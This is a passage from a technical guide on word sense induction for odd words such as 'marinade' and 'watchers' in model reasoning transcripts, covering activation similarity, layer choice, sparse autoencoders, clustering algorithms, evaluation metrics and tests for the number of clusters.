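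The method hides the word under study, which is a weakness when that word is odd. METR's excerpt from GPT-5 contained "must ensure marinade". Many words fit after "must ensure", such as "compliance" and "correctness", whatever the model was using "marinade" for. Asking for substitutes in the pattern "marinade and ___" would keep the word in view. Arefyev and colleagues found that such patterns generally made their best models worse, but they worked with ordinary Russian nouns, whose sense is usually clear from context. Allowing an empty gap as a candidate would also be sensible, because the best substitute for a filler word may be no word at all.

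### Why raw similarity scores mislead

Cosine similarity can be misleading even when the activations contain the right information. Activations from one model tend to share a large component, so they point in roughly the same direction and even unrelated words can score highly. A few values in each vector may also be so large that they almost entirely determine the score. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) cites earlier research on both problems.

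Centring removes the common part by subtracting the average vector. For example, two occurrences with vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98. They look almost identical because the 10 they share is much larger than the values that differ. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1.

Scaling keeps the numbers that vary most from dominating the similarity. Suppose that, after centring, four occurrences have the vectors (50, 1), (50, −1), (−50, 1) and (−50, −1), where the first number depends on the word's position in the transcript and the second on its sense. The first two occurrences have a similarity above 0.99 even though their senses differ. The first and third share a sense, but their similarity is below −0.99. Dividing each number by its typical spread, 50 for the first and 1 for the second, turns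 the vectors into (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both similarities become 0, so sense now counts as much as position.

Both corrections have side effects. Scaling magnifies numbers that hardly vary, some of which will be noise, and fifty occurrences are too few to reliably estimate the spread of several thousand numbers. It is better to estimate the average and the spread from many different words in the same transcripts, separately for each layer. If the analyst subtracts the average of the "watchers" vectors alone, the resulting vectors add up to zero. They can't all point the same way, so some pairs will look dissimilar even if the word has only one sense. The single-sense control shows how much of this dissimilarity to expect.

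Sense may also take up only a small part of an activation. Ait Hou and Hwa found that fewer than 1% of the neurons they measured responded very differently to two senses of a word. They then compared each word's activations with those of its synonyms to find the directions that reflect which word is present. Removing 20 such directions reduced the advantage of shared spelling over shared meaning by 37–51%, and removing 50 reversed it. Removing these directions would be useful for comparing "watchers" with "graders", or "overshadow" with "overshadows", but should matter less for occurrences of a single form, because they all have the same spelling.

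### Which layer to use

Early work on BERT and similar models suggested that almost any layer above the lowest few would work. Loureiro and Jorge (2019), in *LIAAD at SemDeep-5 Challenge*, summed BERT's top four layers. A classifier using these vectors was right 67.7% of the time about whether a word had the same sense in two sentences, against 50% for guessing. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) compared models with human ratings of how close the noun and verb senses of 138 words were. The match improved up to about the fourth layer and then stayed level. Abdine and colleagues used layer 18 of 24 in the large version of BERT, but they chose it for its results on another task, judging translations.

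The choice seems to matter more in newer models that process text from left to right. Scott and colleagues took between 156 and 167 words that each have unrelated meanings, such as "bank", and put each word into two sentences. The table shows the typical cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the two uses.

| Model | Layers | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
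| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The two uses were furthest apart in the middle layers of all three models and closer again in the late ones. Words with related meanings, such as "mouse", followed the same pattern. The late layers still carried the distinction, since the models' next-token predictions differed most there, but it showed up less in the cosine. Someone who takes vectors from the last layer, as is common, could therefore miss a distinction that the model is using.

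These cosines were not corrected for crowding, but crowding probably doesn't explain the peak. Scott and colleagues point out that activations in such models tend to be most crowded in the middle layers, which would make distances there look too small.

A bigger doubt is how much of the distance comes from meaning. One of their pairs is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". In the first sentence, only "The" comes before "bank", so the activation can't reflect the river. They also compared the same words in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The distance in Llama's middle layers was 0.22, well below the 0.55 for words with two meanings. Word order therefore doesn't explain the whole distance, but the sentences in the main pairs also differed in topic and wording. A better comparison would have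 used pairs with different wording but the same sense of the word.

Other results differ somewhat on the best layer. According to *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026), a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues corrected for crowding and found that information about word meaning peaked around layers 6 to 8 of Llama-2's 32, near the lower edge of what Scott and colleagues count as the middle. A layer that works for one model may not work for another.

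The analyst should record every layer, then use the control word that has several senses to choose one before looking at the odd word. A model with 64 layers gives 64 chances to find a split in "watchers", and one of them may look convincing by luck. Mosolova and colleagues guarded against this with BERT by picking the best layer on one set of words and keeping it when they tested a different set. If a split in "watchers" appears at the chosen layer but not at the ones next to it, it is probably weak evidence of a difference in meaning.

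### Sparse autoencoder features

Instead of using the activation directly, an analyst can break it down into parts that may be easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation x from a few directions out of a very large stock:

x ≈ x₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x₀ is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises a large sum of the f's, so most of them become zero. The list of f's can serve as the occurrence vector. Ideally, one feature would be active when "bank" means a lender and another when it means a riverside.

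In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders separate word senses in GPT-2 Small. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences. Half the pairs used a word in the same sense, such as "space" for a gap, and half used it in two senses, such as a gap and outer space. They checked whether the feature with the highest value was the same in both sentences. Autoencoders in deeper layers were better at telling senses apart. Designs that improved the usual trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active features did worse than the plain design, so a good score on the usual measures doesn't show that an autoencoder separates senses well.

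This test is quite harsh because two uses of "space" could have the same strongest feature and differ in all the others. But it also favors the autoencoders, since by default they had trained on text from the same collection of sentence pairs. An autoencoder trained on general text might do worse on an analyst's transcripts.

Ait Hou and Hwa found that between 18% and 36% of the features active on words with several senses responded about equally to two senses. An autoencoder with four times as many features had nearly the same problem. One feature in GPT-2 responded about equally to two senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "cell", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Its automatically generated label was "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". An analyst who found this feature active on "marinade" and trusted the label would get the word's meaning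 completely wrong.

*ICA Lens* (2026) describes a related way to split activations into components without training another network of this kind. It follows "bank" through GPT-2 Small in a passage about both lenders and rivers. All the uses are identical at the input, but their mixtures of components differ in later layers. This is a case study, so it doesn't show how often the method separates senses correctly.

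The main risk is that the autoencoder has no feature for the word's unusual use, especially if it was trained on ordinary text or on an earlier checkpoint. The analyst can check this by measuring how much of each activation the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If the error is much larger for "marinade" than for the control words, the features probably omit something important, and the original activations are safer to use.

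### Reading a closed model's transcripts with an open one

Outsiders can't access the activations of o3 or GPT-5, but they can run an open model, such as Qwen2.5-32B, on the transcripts and record its activations. These vectors show how Qwen represents "marinade", which may have little connection to how GPT-5 used the word.

The main drawback of a stand-in model is that it lacks whatever the closed model learned about the word in training. If reinforcement learning gave "marinade" a special use in GPT-5, that use is in GPT-5's parameters, and Qwen's vectors can reflect it only as far as the surrounding text reveals it. Even an open model from the same company may not help, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reportedly doesn't use the odd vocabulary at all. The stand-in may also split the word into different tokens, and published transcripts often lack the full instructions the original model was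 given.

If the stand-in's vectors for "watchers" fall into two groups, the word occurs in two kinds of context, but the closed model could still be using it in the same sense in both. If the vectors form one group, the closed model might still be using the word in different senses that Qwen never learned to distinguish. Substitute lists are less affected by this problem than activations, because they describe what fits the context and don't depend on the stand-in having learned the odd word. For the same reason, they are even weaker evidence of the sense in which the closed model used it.

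An analyst could train the stand-in on some of the transcripts and check whether it gets better at predicting where "marinade" occurs in the rest. If it does, it has learned something about how the word is used, though not necessarily what the original model learned. The analyst could also use two open models to measure directly how much is lost by using a stand-in. Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma new words whose intended effects they had chosen. An analyst could similarly teach one model a word with two known senses, give its writing to a second model that had never seen the word, and count how often the second model's vectors group an occurrence with the right sense.

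## Grouping the vectors into candidate senses

Once each occurrence of "watchers" has a vector, the analyst can sort the vectors into groups and ask whether each group looks like a sense. Researchers call this word sense induction. It needs no dictionary, so it suits a word used in a way that no dictionary covers. But most algorithms will split a word into groups even if it has only one sense, so the groups are only candidates until the analyst tests whether they are real.

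### Similar contexts as a sign of similar meaning

People often work out what an unfamiliar word means from the words around it. *Automatic Word Sense Discrimination* (Schütze, 1998) turned this into a method by treating a sense as a group of occurrences with similar contexts. Schütze separated this grouping from saying what each sense is, which is the only step that needs outside knowledge, such as a dictionary.

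Schütze built a vector for each word by counting which words appeared near it in 60.5 million words of New York Times text, since he had no language model to supply activations. "Judge" often appears near "legal" and "tailor" near "clothes", so their vectors point in different directions. To represent one occurrence of "suit", he added up the vectors of the words around it. If those were "law", "judge" and "statute", the total pointed towards "legal", even if "legal" wasn't among them. An algorithm then grouped these totals, and the average of each group, its centroid, represented a sense. He assigned each new occurrence to the group with the nearest centroid.

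He tested this on ten ambiguous words, such as "suit" and "tank", and ten artificial ones. He made each artificial word by replacing two unrelated phrases, such as "league baseball" and "square feet", with a single made-up item, so he knew the correct sense of every occurrence. His best settings separated the two main senses correctly about 90% of the time, compared with an average of about 61% for always choosing the more common sense. But the test left out any sense that made up less than 15% of a word's uses, so it shows little about how well the method finds rare senses.

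The method also failed on senses that can appear in text on any subject. When Schütze sorted the occurrences of "train" into ten groups, all ten were assigned to the railway sense and none to the teaching sense. The score was still 74%, because 74% of the occurrences were about railways.

Grouping by topic can also split a single sense. *KSU KDD* (2013) describes a system that grouped 27 occurrences of "promotion" by topic. The 13 in which it meant encouragement ended up in four groups, including one about business and one about war. A rare sense, a promotional issue of a newspaper, went into a group about money because the passage contained a lot of numbers. Some researchers accept this kind of error so that they can work at a larger scale. The *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* describes a design that uses the topic of a text as an easy substitute for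 sense. That wouldn't work for "watchers", since the analyst is trying to find out whether its sense changes with the topic.

### Average-linkage clustering, step by step

Current methods mostly follow Schütze's plan but start from activations or lists of substitutes. A common algorithm is agglomerative clustering, which starts with each occurrence in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. In the average-linkage version, the similarity of two groups is the average similarity over all pairs with one occurrence from each.

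Here are six invented occurrences of "watchers". In each, the relevant context comes before the word, because in most current models later text can't affect the activation at that word.

| | Passage | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | My answer gets its score from the watchers | (5, 0) |
| B | The hidden tests belong to the watchers | (4, 3) |
| C | The output then goes to the watchers | (3, 4) |
| D | The gate log goes to the watchers | (−3, 4) |
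| E | At night the gate belongs to the watchers | (−5, 0) |
| F | On the wall stood the watchers | (−4, −3) |

Every vector has length 5, so the cosine similarity of two of them is (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / 25. For B and C it is (12 + 12) / 25, or 0.96. The full set is:

| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.60 | −1.00 | −0.80 |
| B | | 0.96 | 0.00 | −0.80 | −1.00 |
| C | | | 0.28 | −0.60 | −0.96 |
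| D | | | | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| E | | | | | 0.80 |

The algorithm then makes five merges:

1. B and C merge at 0.96, the highest similarity in the table.
2. E and F merge at 0.80. A and B also score 0.80, but B now belongs to a group with C, and A's average similarity to that group is (0.80 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.70.
3. A joins B and C at 0.70.
4. D joins E and F at (0.60 + 0.00) / 2 = 0.30. Its average similarity to A, B and C is lower, at −0.11.
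5. The two remaining groups merge at −0.61.

To get the groups, the analyst picks a similarity threshold and ignores merges below it. A threshold of 0 gives two groups, A–B–C and D–E–F, while 0.5 gives three, with D on its own. The big drop in similarity between the fourth and fifth merges suggests two groups, but the drop is often less obvious in real data.

The control words can help set the cut, which should keep the single-sense control in one group and split the other control into its known senses. Many studies instead choose the number of groups by silhouette score, which compares each occurrence's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. This score is undefined for a single group, so a program that relies on it will always split a word into at least two groups, even if the word has only one sense.

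### What other algorithms assume

K-means requires the number of groups in advance. It places that many centres, assigns each occurrence to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its occurrences, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. This tends to make the total squared distance from the centres small, which works well for round groups of similar size.

K-means works badly for a rare sense. Suppose 40 occurrences of "watchers" sit at position 0 on a line, 40 at position 4 and 2 at position 10. The first 80 share a sense but come from two kinds of task, and the last 2 have a second sense. Putting the rare sense in its own group leaves the other 80 occurrences each 2 away from their centre, so the total squared distance is 80 × 2² = 320. Grouping the rare occurrences with those at position 4 reduces the total to about 69. Because k-means tries to minimise this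 total, with two groups it would tend to split the common sense and hide the rare one.

Average linkage would get this example right. The occurrences at 0 and 4 are closer to each other than either set is to those at 10, so they merge first, however many there are. But a single garbled passage can also end up in a group of its own. Arefyev and colleagues had this problem with outliers, and one of their remedies was to make more groups than they wanted, keep the largest ones, and move everything else to the nearest of those. For an odd word, that could break up a group that holds a rare sense, so the analyst should read the small groups before dissolving them.

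A mixture model treats each group as a cloud of points with its own centre, spread and share of the occurrences. The analyst can choose the number of groups by penalising each extra one, which, unlike the silhouette score, allows for a single group. But the model requires estimating many quantities. Even if the analyst reduces each vector to ten numbers, a cloud with an unrestricted shape requires 10 for its centre, 55 for its spread and 1 for its share. Fifty occurrences are too few for that, so the analyst would have to restrict the shape, for example by assuming round clouds.

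X-means, a version of k-means that chooses the number of groups, can also return a single group. When Mosolova and colleagues compared it with agglomerative clustering on activations from the large version of BERT, X-means scored 2.5 points higher for nouns and 2.6 points lower for verbs. They suggest that X-means makes fewer groups, which helps with nouns because nouns have fewer senses on average.

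Density-based clustering finds regions where the vectors are crowded together. The analyst chooses a radius and a minimum number of neighbours, and the algorithm labels occurrences in sparse regions as noise instead of assigning them to a group. This suits a word such as "marinade" if a few of its uses are slips. But if the minimum is five neighbours, a sense with only four occurrences will also be labelled as noise. Copies of a stock phrase will also form a crowded region unless the analyst has merged them first.

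Graph clustering can start from judgements about pairs of occurrences. A person or a model decides whether the two occurrences in each pair have the same sense, and the algorithm finds the grouping that contradicts the fewest judgements. Comparing every pair among n contexts takes n(n − 1)/2 judgements. The 15 distinct contexts of "marinade" mentioned earlier would need 105, which is feasible by hand, while a hundred contexts would need 4,950.

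The judgements may also conflict. Someone might judge that P matches Q and Q matches R, but P doesn't match R. Any grouping of the three then contradicts at least one judgement. A few such cases may be due to carelessness, but many would suggest that the word's meaning varies gradually across its uses.

For an odd word with a few dozen distinct contexts, average linkage is probably the best starting point, because it can keep a small group separate and the analyst can check every merge. Pairwise judgements are better with fewer than about twenty contexts. Mixture models and density-based methods become more useful with several hundred.

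### Occurrences that fit two senses

All these groupings put each occurrence in at most one group, but an occurrence may fit two. Soft clustering allows an occurrence to belong, for example, 60% to one group and 40% to another. Mixture models produce these percentages automatically, since they estimate the probability that each occurrence came from each group.

Amrami and Goldberg (2019), in *Towards better substitution-based word sense induction*, let each occurrence of a word belong partly to several groups. They drew several random lists of likely substitutes for each occurrence and grouped the lists instead of the occurrences. If 12 of 20 lists for one occurrence of "watchers" fell in a group with "graders" and "reviewers", and 8 in a group with "guards" and "sentries", that occurrence would belong 60% to the first group and 40% to the second.

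Mosolova and colleagues began with ten groups for every word and merged the weak ones into the strong ones. They counted a group as strong if it was the most probable one for at least two occurrences, so a sense that appeared only once would disappear.

An occurrence may split 50–50 between two senses because the passage supports both, because the vector missed something a reader would notice, or because the algorithm has cut one broad sense in half. To narrow down the cause, the analyst can compare these occurrences with those labellers marked "cannot tell". If people find them easy to classify, the vectors probably missed something.

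### Comparing the groups with ordinary words

A word's groups are easier to interpret when compared with those of other words. In *To Word Senses and Beyond*, Liétard, Denis and Keller (2024) first grouped the occurrences of each word separately (the local step), then averaged the vectors in each group and clustered these averages across the whole vocabulary (the global step). In one of their examples, "trial" can mean a court case or a test of skill, and the second sense should end up in the same group as "test" in "a test of strength".

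In the "watchers" example, the average of A, B and C is (4, 2.33), and the average of D, E and F is (−4, 0.33). Suppose that in the same transcripts "graders" has the average vector (3, 1) and "guards" has (−3, 1). The first group's similarity to "graders" is 0.98 and the second group's similarity to "guards" is 0.97, which suggests "graders" as a gloss for the first group and "guards" for the second. If both groups had been close to "graders", the local step would probably have split one sense in two. Because this comparison involves different words, the analyst should first remove the directions that reflect spelling, as described in the previous section.

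Liétard and colleagues tested the method on 1,560 English nouns in SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have labelled words with dictionary senses. They used BERT's activations for about 30 occurrences of each noun. When they applied agglomerative clustering to each noun separately, the number of groups barely correlated with the number of senses (0.04). The global step raised the correlation to 0.46 and the groups' score on B-cubed, a measure explained below, from 0.77 to 0.80. An existing method based on finding closely connected substitutes in a graph scored only 0.46, perhaps because it was designed for much larger samples.

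Mosolova and colleagues point out that the B-cubed average in these results weights every noun equally, although nouns with more occurrences usually get more weight. Liétard and colleagues chose their settings using human labels for a tenth of the meanings. Nobody has such labels for "watchers", so an analyst would have to choose the settings using control words.

The global step can merge local groups but can't split them, so it is safer to make slightly too many groups in the local step than too few.

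An odd word may also have no ordinary equivalent. In SemCor, 88% of the meanings appeared with only one word. For the remaining 12%, the two-step method recovered which words shared a meaning better than methods that never linked different words (0.62 against about 0.50). Over all the meanings, it did no better than the best of those methods (0.66 against 0.71). An analyst should therefore set a minimum similarity for the global step, so that a group of "marinade" uses can stay separate when no other word's group is close enough.

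### Naming a group

The best occurrences to read first are those closest to a group's centroid, which in the example are B for the first group and E for the second. With real data, an analyst might read the ten closest passages in each group and write a short description that fits all ten, such as "whoever scores the model's work" or "guards in a story".

The borderline occurrences show how far the description extends. D belongs to the second group, but it is more similar to C, from the first group, than to F. The people in D read a log at a gate, so they might be guards, inspectors or both. If most of the borderline passages were like this, "guards" would be too narrow, and "people who keep watch over something in the story" might be a better description.

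The nearest ordinary words are a useful check, but they can mislead. Liétard and colleagues examined 123 of their groups that contained at least two words. In groups of two, 66% of the pairs were synonyms or close to it, 26% were merely related and 8% were unrelated. In groups of four or more words, 48% were merely related. The related groups included "dirt", "sand" and "mud", as well as opposites such as "man" and "woman". A group of "watchers" vectors could similarly lie near "contestants" because the two words appear in the same stories, even though they refer to people on opposite sides.

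A language model could draft the descriptions of the groups, since Mosolova and colleagues found that models sometimes gave groups interpretable names when asked to sort sentences by sense. Whether a model or a person drafts them, someone who hasn't seen the groups should use the descriptions to sort new passages. If the result doesn't match the algorithm's sorting, the descriptions don't capture what separates the vectors. If it does match, the descriptions are still only interpretations, which the analyst can test by changing the text or the activations.

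### Measuring agreement with human labels

Researchers test how well induction works by comparing its groups with senses that people have assigned. Suppose people label eight occurrences of "match" as text searches and two as games. An algorithm puts six of the text searches in one group, and the other two in a second group with both games.

B-cubed scores each occurrence and then takes the average. An occurrence's precision is the share of its group that has the same label, counting itself. Its recall is the share of all occurrences with that label that are in its group. The six searches in the first group have a precision of 1, and the four occurrences in the second have 0.5, so the average is 0.8. Recall is 6/8 for the first six, 2/8 for the other two searches and 1 for the games, which averages 0.7. The final score combines the two averages:

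F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.8 × 0.7 / 1.5 ≈ 0.75.

Putting all ten occurrences in one group, without looking at the text, scores higher than the algorithm that brought the two game uses together. Precision is (8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.68 and recall is 1, so F is about 0.81.

The adjusted Rand index counts pairs and corrects for chance:

ARI = (both − expected) / (average − expected).

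"Both" is the number of pairs that share a label and a group. "Average" is the mean of the number that share a label and the number that share a group, and "expected" is the number that would share both by chance. The ten occurrences make 45 pairs, of which 29 share a label, 21 share a group and 17 share both. The average is therefore 25 and the expected number is 29 × 21 / 45, or about 13.5, so the index is (17 − 13.5) / (25 − 13.5), or about 0.30. Groups that match the labels perfectly score 1, and putting all ten occurrences in one group scores 0 because it does no better than chance.

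The index also can't distinguish small errors from large ones when every occurrence has the same label. Any split then scores 0, whether it separates one occurrence from the rest or divides the occurrences in half. B-cubed penalises the second error much more. Mosolova and colleagues prefer B-cubed because, of the seven measures they compared, only it met all four requirements they considered. One of these is that adding an occurrence that doesn't belong should lower the score more when the group is clean than when it is already mixed.

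### Results on ordinary words

*SemEval-2010 Task 14* (Manandhar, Klapaftis and colleagues, 2010) was the first large comparison of this kind to separate learning the senses from applying them to new text. It tested 26 systems on text containing 50 nouns and 50 verbs, with an average of 3.79 senses each. It scored the results with V-measure, which combines how pure the groups are with how well they keep uses of the same sense together, and with the paired F-score, which resembles B-cubed but counts pairs of uses.

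| | Groups per word | V-measure | Paired F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one group | 1 | 0 | 63.5 |
| Best system by paired F-score | 1.02 | 0 | 63.3 |
| Best system by V-measure (Hermit) | 10.78 | 16.2 | 26.7 |

No system achieved a higher paired F-score than putting all uses of a word in one group, and the system that came closest rarely split a word's uses into separate groups. Hermit ranked first of 26 by V-measure but 25th by paired F-score. Manandhar and colleagues found that V-measure tends to favour systems that make too many groups, and concluded that the field had no unbiased way to evaluate groupings.

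SemEval-2013 had 50 target words and allowed an occurrence to have several senses with different weights. Its labels show how much human judgements can depend on the procedure. In the practice data, three untrained annotators rated how well each dictionary sense applied, and occurrences had an average of 4.97 applicable senses. The test data came from other texts, and the organisers labelled it themselves on a different scale, with an average of 1.12 senses per occurrence.

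Later systems did better on both tests. Abdine and colleagues trained a small network to give similar vectors to a word in a sentence and in an automatic paraphrase of that sentence, then grouped the vectors by average linkage. On the 2010 data, their system had a paired F-score of 67.7 and a V-measure of 44.8. But such progress depends partly on the measure. When Mosolova and colleagues reran Amrami and Goldberg's system on the same data, it scored higher than simply putting all uses of a word in one group on the paired F-score (70.7 against 63.5), but lower on B-cubed (52.8 against 64.1).

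Both tests also concentrated on words with several senses, so they revealed little about whether systems could keep all uses of a word in one group when appropriate. Mosolova and colleagues therefore took a more natural sample from SemCor, which included words with only one sense and averaged just under two senses per word. The scores below are B-cubed, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
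| Everything in one group | 73.6 |
| PolyLM, a model trained to learn several senses per word | 73.0 |
| BERT activations, agglomerative clustering | 71.1 |
| GPT-4o, asked to sort the sentences | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, asked to sort the sentences | 64.2 |
| Every occurrence in its own group | 24.1 |

With the extra Wikibooks sentences described earlier, grouping uses by BERT's activations matched the score from putting every use of a word in one group. On a new set of words, the same method scored 74.0 and the single group scored 74.4. A system that used Wiktionary scored 76.0, but it took the number of senses for each word from the dictionary, which can't show how many senses a language model gives "marinade".

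Putting all of a word's occurrences in one group scores so well because recall is always perfect and precision is usually high. Many words have a single sense, so any split lowers the score, and most others have one sense that is much more common than the rest. The agglomerative method was also at a disadvantage because it chose the number of groups by silhouette score, which made it split every word with at least three occurrences. This can't be the whole explanation, since X-means could keep all of a word's occurrences together and scored about the same.

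The language models in this test date from 2024, and newer ones might do much better. The Llama models tended to stop following the task after about 300 sentences, and all the language models sometimes refused or asked for a list of senses. Even so, Llama 3.3 70B scored 68.7 on verbs, compared with 65.7 for putting every use of a word in one group. Verbs have the most senses, so there was more to gain from separating their uses.

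These results show that current methods are bad at deciding whether a word should be split at all, which is the first thing to decide about "watchers". An algorithm may still be able to separate two clearly different senses.

### Words that a model invented

The studies described here applied word sense induction to ordinary words, almost entirely in text written by people. None applied it to a word that a model had invented or given a new use, though such a study may have appeared elsewhere. Benchmarks of ordinary words can't replace that study, because BERT learned words like "trial" and "bank" from a huge number of examples and annotators could look up their senses. BERT didn't have that many examples of "marinade" as GPT-5 uses it in its reasoning, and annotators can't look up what it means there.

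The nearest existing work, Sketch Engine's *CoNLL-2025* (2025), describes a competition that doesn't need a dictionary. Many annotators group the same sentences, each using their own set of senses. The score is a version of the adjusted Rand index that gives less weight to pairs of sentences on which annotators disagree. An analyst could score groups of "watchers" this way, but should also report how many pairs were disputed, because many disputes might mean that the word is vague.

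*Detecting Subtle Sense Shift with Polysemy-Aware Trends* (Herman and Rychlý, 2026) looks for shifts in word senses in dated web text. A similar approach might work for words that change during training, with checkpoints in place of dates.

A more direct test would use artificial words like Schütze's. An analyst could replace two ordinary words from the transcripts, such as "spreadsheet" and "villager", with the same made-up string, run the edited text through the model, group the activations at that string, and check whether the groups match the two original words. As with the control words, the string should occur as often as the odd word. The test could be too easy, since Schütze found that artificial words were generally easier to separate than real ones. It could also be too hard, because the model has not learned the string in training and must infer its meaning from context alone.

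## Testing whether there is more than one group

An algorithm set to find three groups will return three, whether or not the vectors fall into groups. Suppose an analyst has reduced each of 200 occurrences of "watchers" to a single number, and the numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 12. K-means will split them at 6 if set to find two groups, and at 4 and 8 if set to find three, even though there is no break in the data at any of those points.

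Many systems for ordinary words have this problem. Abdine and colleagues followed earlier work in using seven groups for every word, and PolyLM allows each word eight senses. Abdine and colleagues also tried estimating the number for each word, but their best system's overall score was 55.1 either way on the SemEval-2010 data, where most words have several senses.

### The silhouette score

The silhouette score of an occurrence is

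(b − a) / (the larger of a and b),

where a is its average distance from the rest of its group and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. The score for a whole grouping is the average over all occurrences and can range from −1 to 1.

Cutting the evenly spread line at 6 gives an average silhouette score of 0.63, which could be mistaken for good evidence of two groups. If half the occurrences were spread from 0 to 4 and the other half from 8 to 12, the average would be 0.83. The silhouette score has no null hypothesis, meaning a description of what the data would look like if there were no separate groups, so an analyst who sees only the 0.63 can't tell that an unbroken line would score the same.

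The silhouette score can also be far too low when the vectors have many dimensions. Suppose each vector has 4,000 numbers, each varying independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the centres of two senses are 20 apart, which is far enough that the senses don't overlap. Random differences across the 4,000 numbers add up, so two occurrences with the same sense are typically √8,000, or about 89.4, apart, while two with different senses are √8,400, or about 91.7, apart. The silhouette score is only about 0.02. The effect should be milder in real activations, which vary mainly along far fewer directions, but it is still a good reason to reduce the vectors to a few dozen numbers before testing them.

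### The gap statistic

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed comparing the real grouping with groupings of data that has no groups. Let Wₖ be the total squared distance of occurrences from their group's centre when there are k groups. The gap statistic is

Gap(k) = average of log Wₖ in the reference data − log Wₖ in the real data.

A common null hypothesis is that the occurrences are spread evenly over the range of the data. The analyst generates perhaps 100 such random data sets, groups each one with the same algorithm, and averages the variation within groups across them. The gap is how far the variation within the real groups falls below that average, so a large gap means that the real groups are tighter than an even spread would produce.

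The table applies this to the 200 occurrences spread from 0 to 4 and from 8 to 12. The reference values are those for a large sample spread evenly from 0 to 12. All logarithms are natural.

| Groups | W, real data | W, reference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,467 | 2,400 | −0.37 |
| 2 | 267 | 600 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 167 | 267 | 0.47 |

The rule is to choose the smallest number of groups whose gap is at least as large as the gap for one more group, after allowing for random error in the simulations. One group fails because its gap, −0.37, is well below the gap for two groups, 0.81, but two groups pass. For the unbroken line, the real and reference values are the same, so every gap is about 0 and the rule selects one group. Cutting that line in half reduces W by 75%, from 2,400 to 600, but W falls just as much in the reference data.

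The gap statistic usually did better than other methods in Tibshirani and colleagues' simulations. But Mohajer, Englmeier and Schmid (2011), in *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function*, found conditions in which it fails, some of which are likely to apply to an unusual word. They simulated two groups of 50 points each. With 2 dimensions, the statistic correctly chose two groups. With 100, the gap kept rising as they fitted more groups, so the stopping rule was never met.

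They also varied the relative sizes of two groups whose centres were five standard deviations apart. The gap statistic found both groups when one was up to four times as large as the other, but only one group when the ratio was 8 to 1 or 16 to 1. The smaller group still had 170 members at 8 to 1, so a shortage of data was not the cause. A sense that accounts for 5% of a word's uses is outnumbered 19 to 1, so the statistic would probably miss it.

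The null hypothesis is also easy to reject when there aren't two groups. If most uses of "watchers" are alike and the rest become gradually less similar to them, the vectors are unevenly spread without forming two groups. Mohajer and colleagues cite earlier reports that the statistic can fail on lopsided data of this kind and that it tends to find too many groups.

### The dip test

The dip test's null hypothesis is that the data has a single peak. The dip is the largest difference between the data's cumulative distribution (the share of values below each point) and that of the closest distribution with one peak. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) explains that the dip is zero for a distribution with one peak and above zero for one with several. A random sample nearly always has a small dip, so the test checks whether the dip is larger than chance would produce.

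The test works on single numbers, not vectors, so *An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation* (Ackerman, Adolfsson and Brownstein, 2016) applies it to the distances between all pairs of points. Two tight groups produce many short distances within groups and many long ones between them, which gives two peaks. Five equally spaced groups could also produce two peaks, so the number of peaks isn't necessarily the number of groups.

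Ackerman and colleagues tried this on 17 kinds of simulated data, with 1,000 data sets of each kind. The dip test found groups in at least 97.9% of the data sets that had them, and never in single clouds without outliers. But the data had at most ten dimensions. In the example with 4,000 dimensions, the distances would cluster around 89.4 and 91.7 with a spread of about 1 each, so the two peaks would barely be distinct.

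When a single cloud of points had a few outliers, the dip test still found one group, but Silverman's test, which measures how much smoothing it takes to leave only one peak, found more than one. For an odd word, the outliers might be slips or a rare sense. If 95 occurrences have one sense and 5 have another, only 475 of the 4,950 pairwise distances are between senses, so the dip test may well miss the rare sense. It makes sense to run both tests and, if they disagree, read the outlying passages.

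An analyst might also want to test whether two groups an algorithm has found are really separate. An ordinary test for a difference between averages is useless here, because the algorithm splits the data into groups that differ. *Post-clustering difference testing* instead applies the dip test to one measurement across the members of both groups, to see whether they form a continuum.

With 50 occurrences and 4,000 numbers per vector, some direction will almost certainly separate any two sets of occurrences perfectly, even if the sets were chosen at random. The analyst should therefore choose the direction to measure along without looking at the "watchers" vectors, for example by using the line from the average "guards" vector to the average "graders" vector.

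### Stability under resampling

The analyst can also check whether the same groups appear in a different sample. They randomly split the occurrences into two halves and group each half separately. They then assign each occurrence in the second half to the nearest group centre from the first half, and count how many pairs that shared a group in the second half's own grouping still share one. They repeat this with many random splits.

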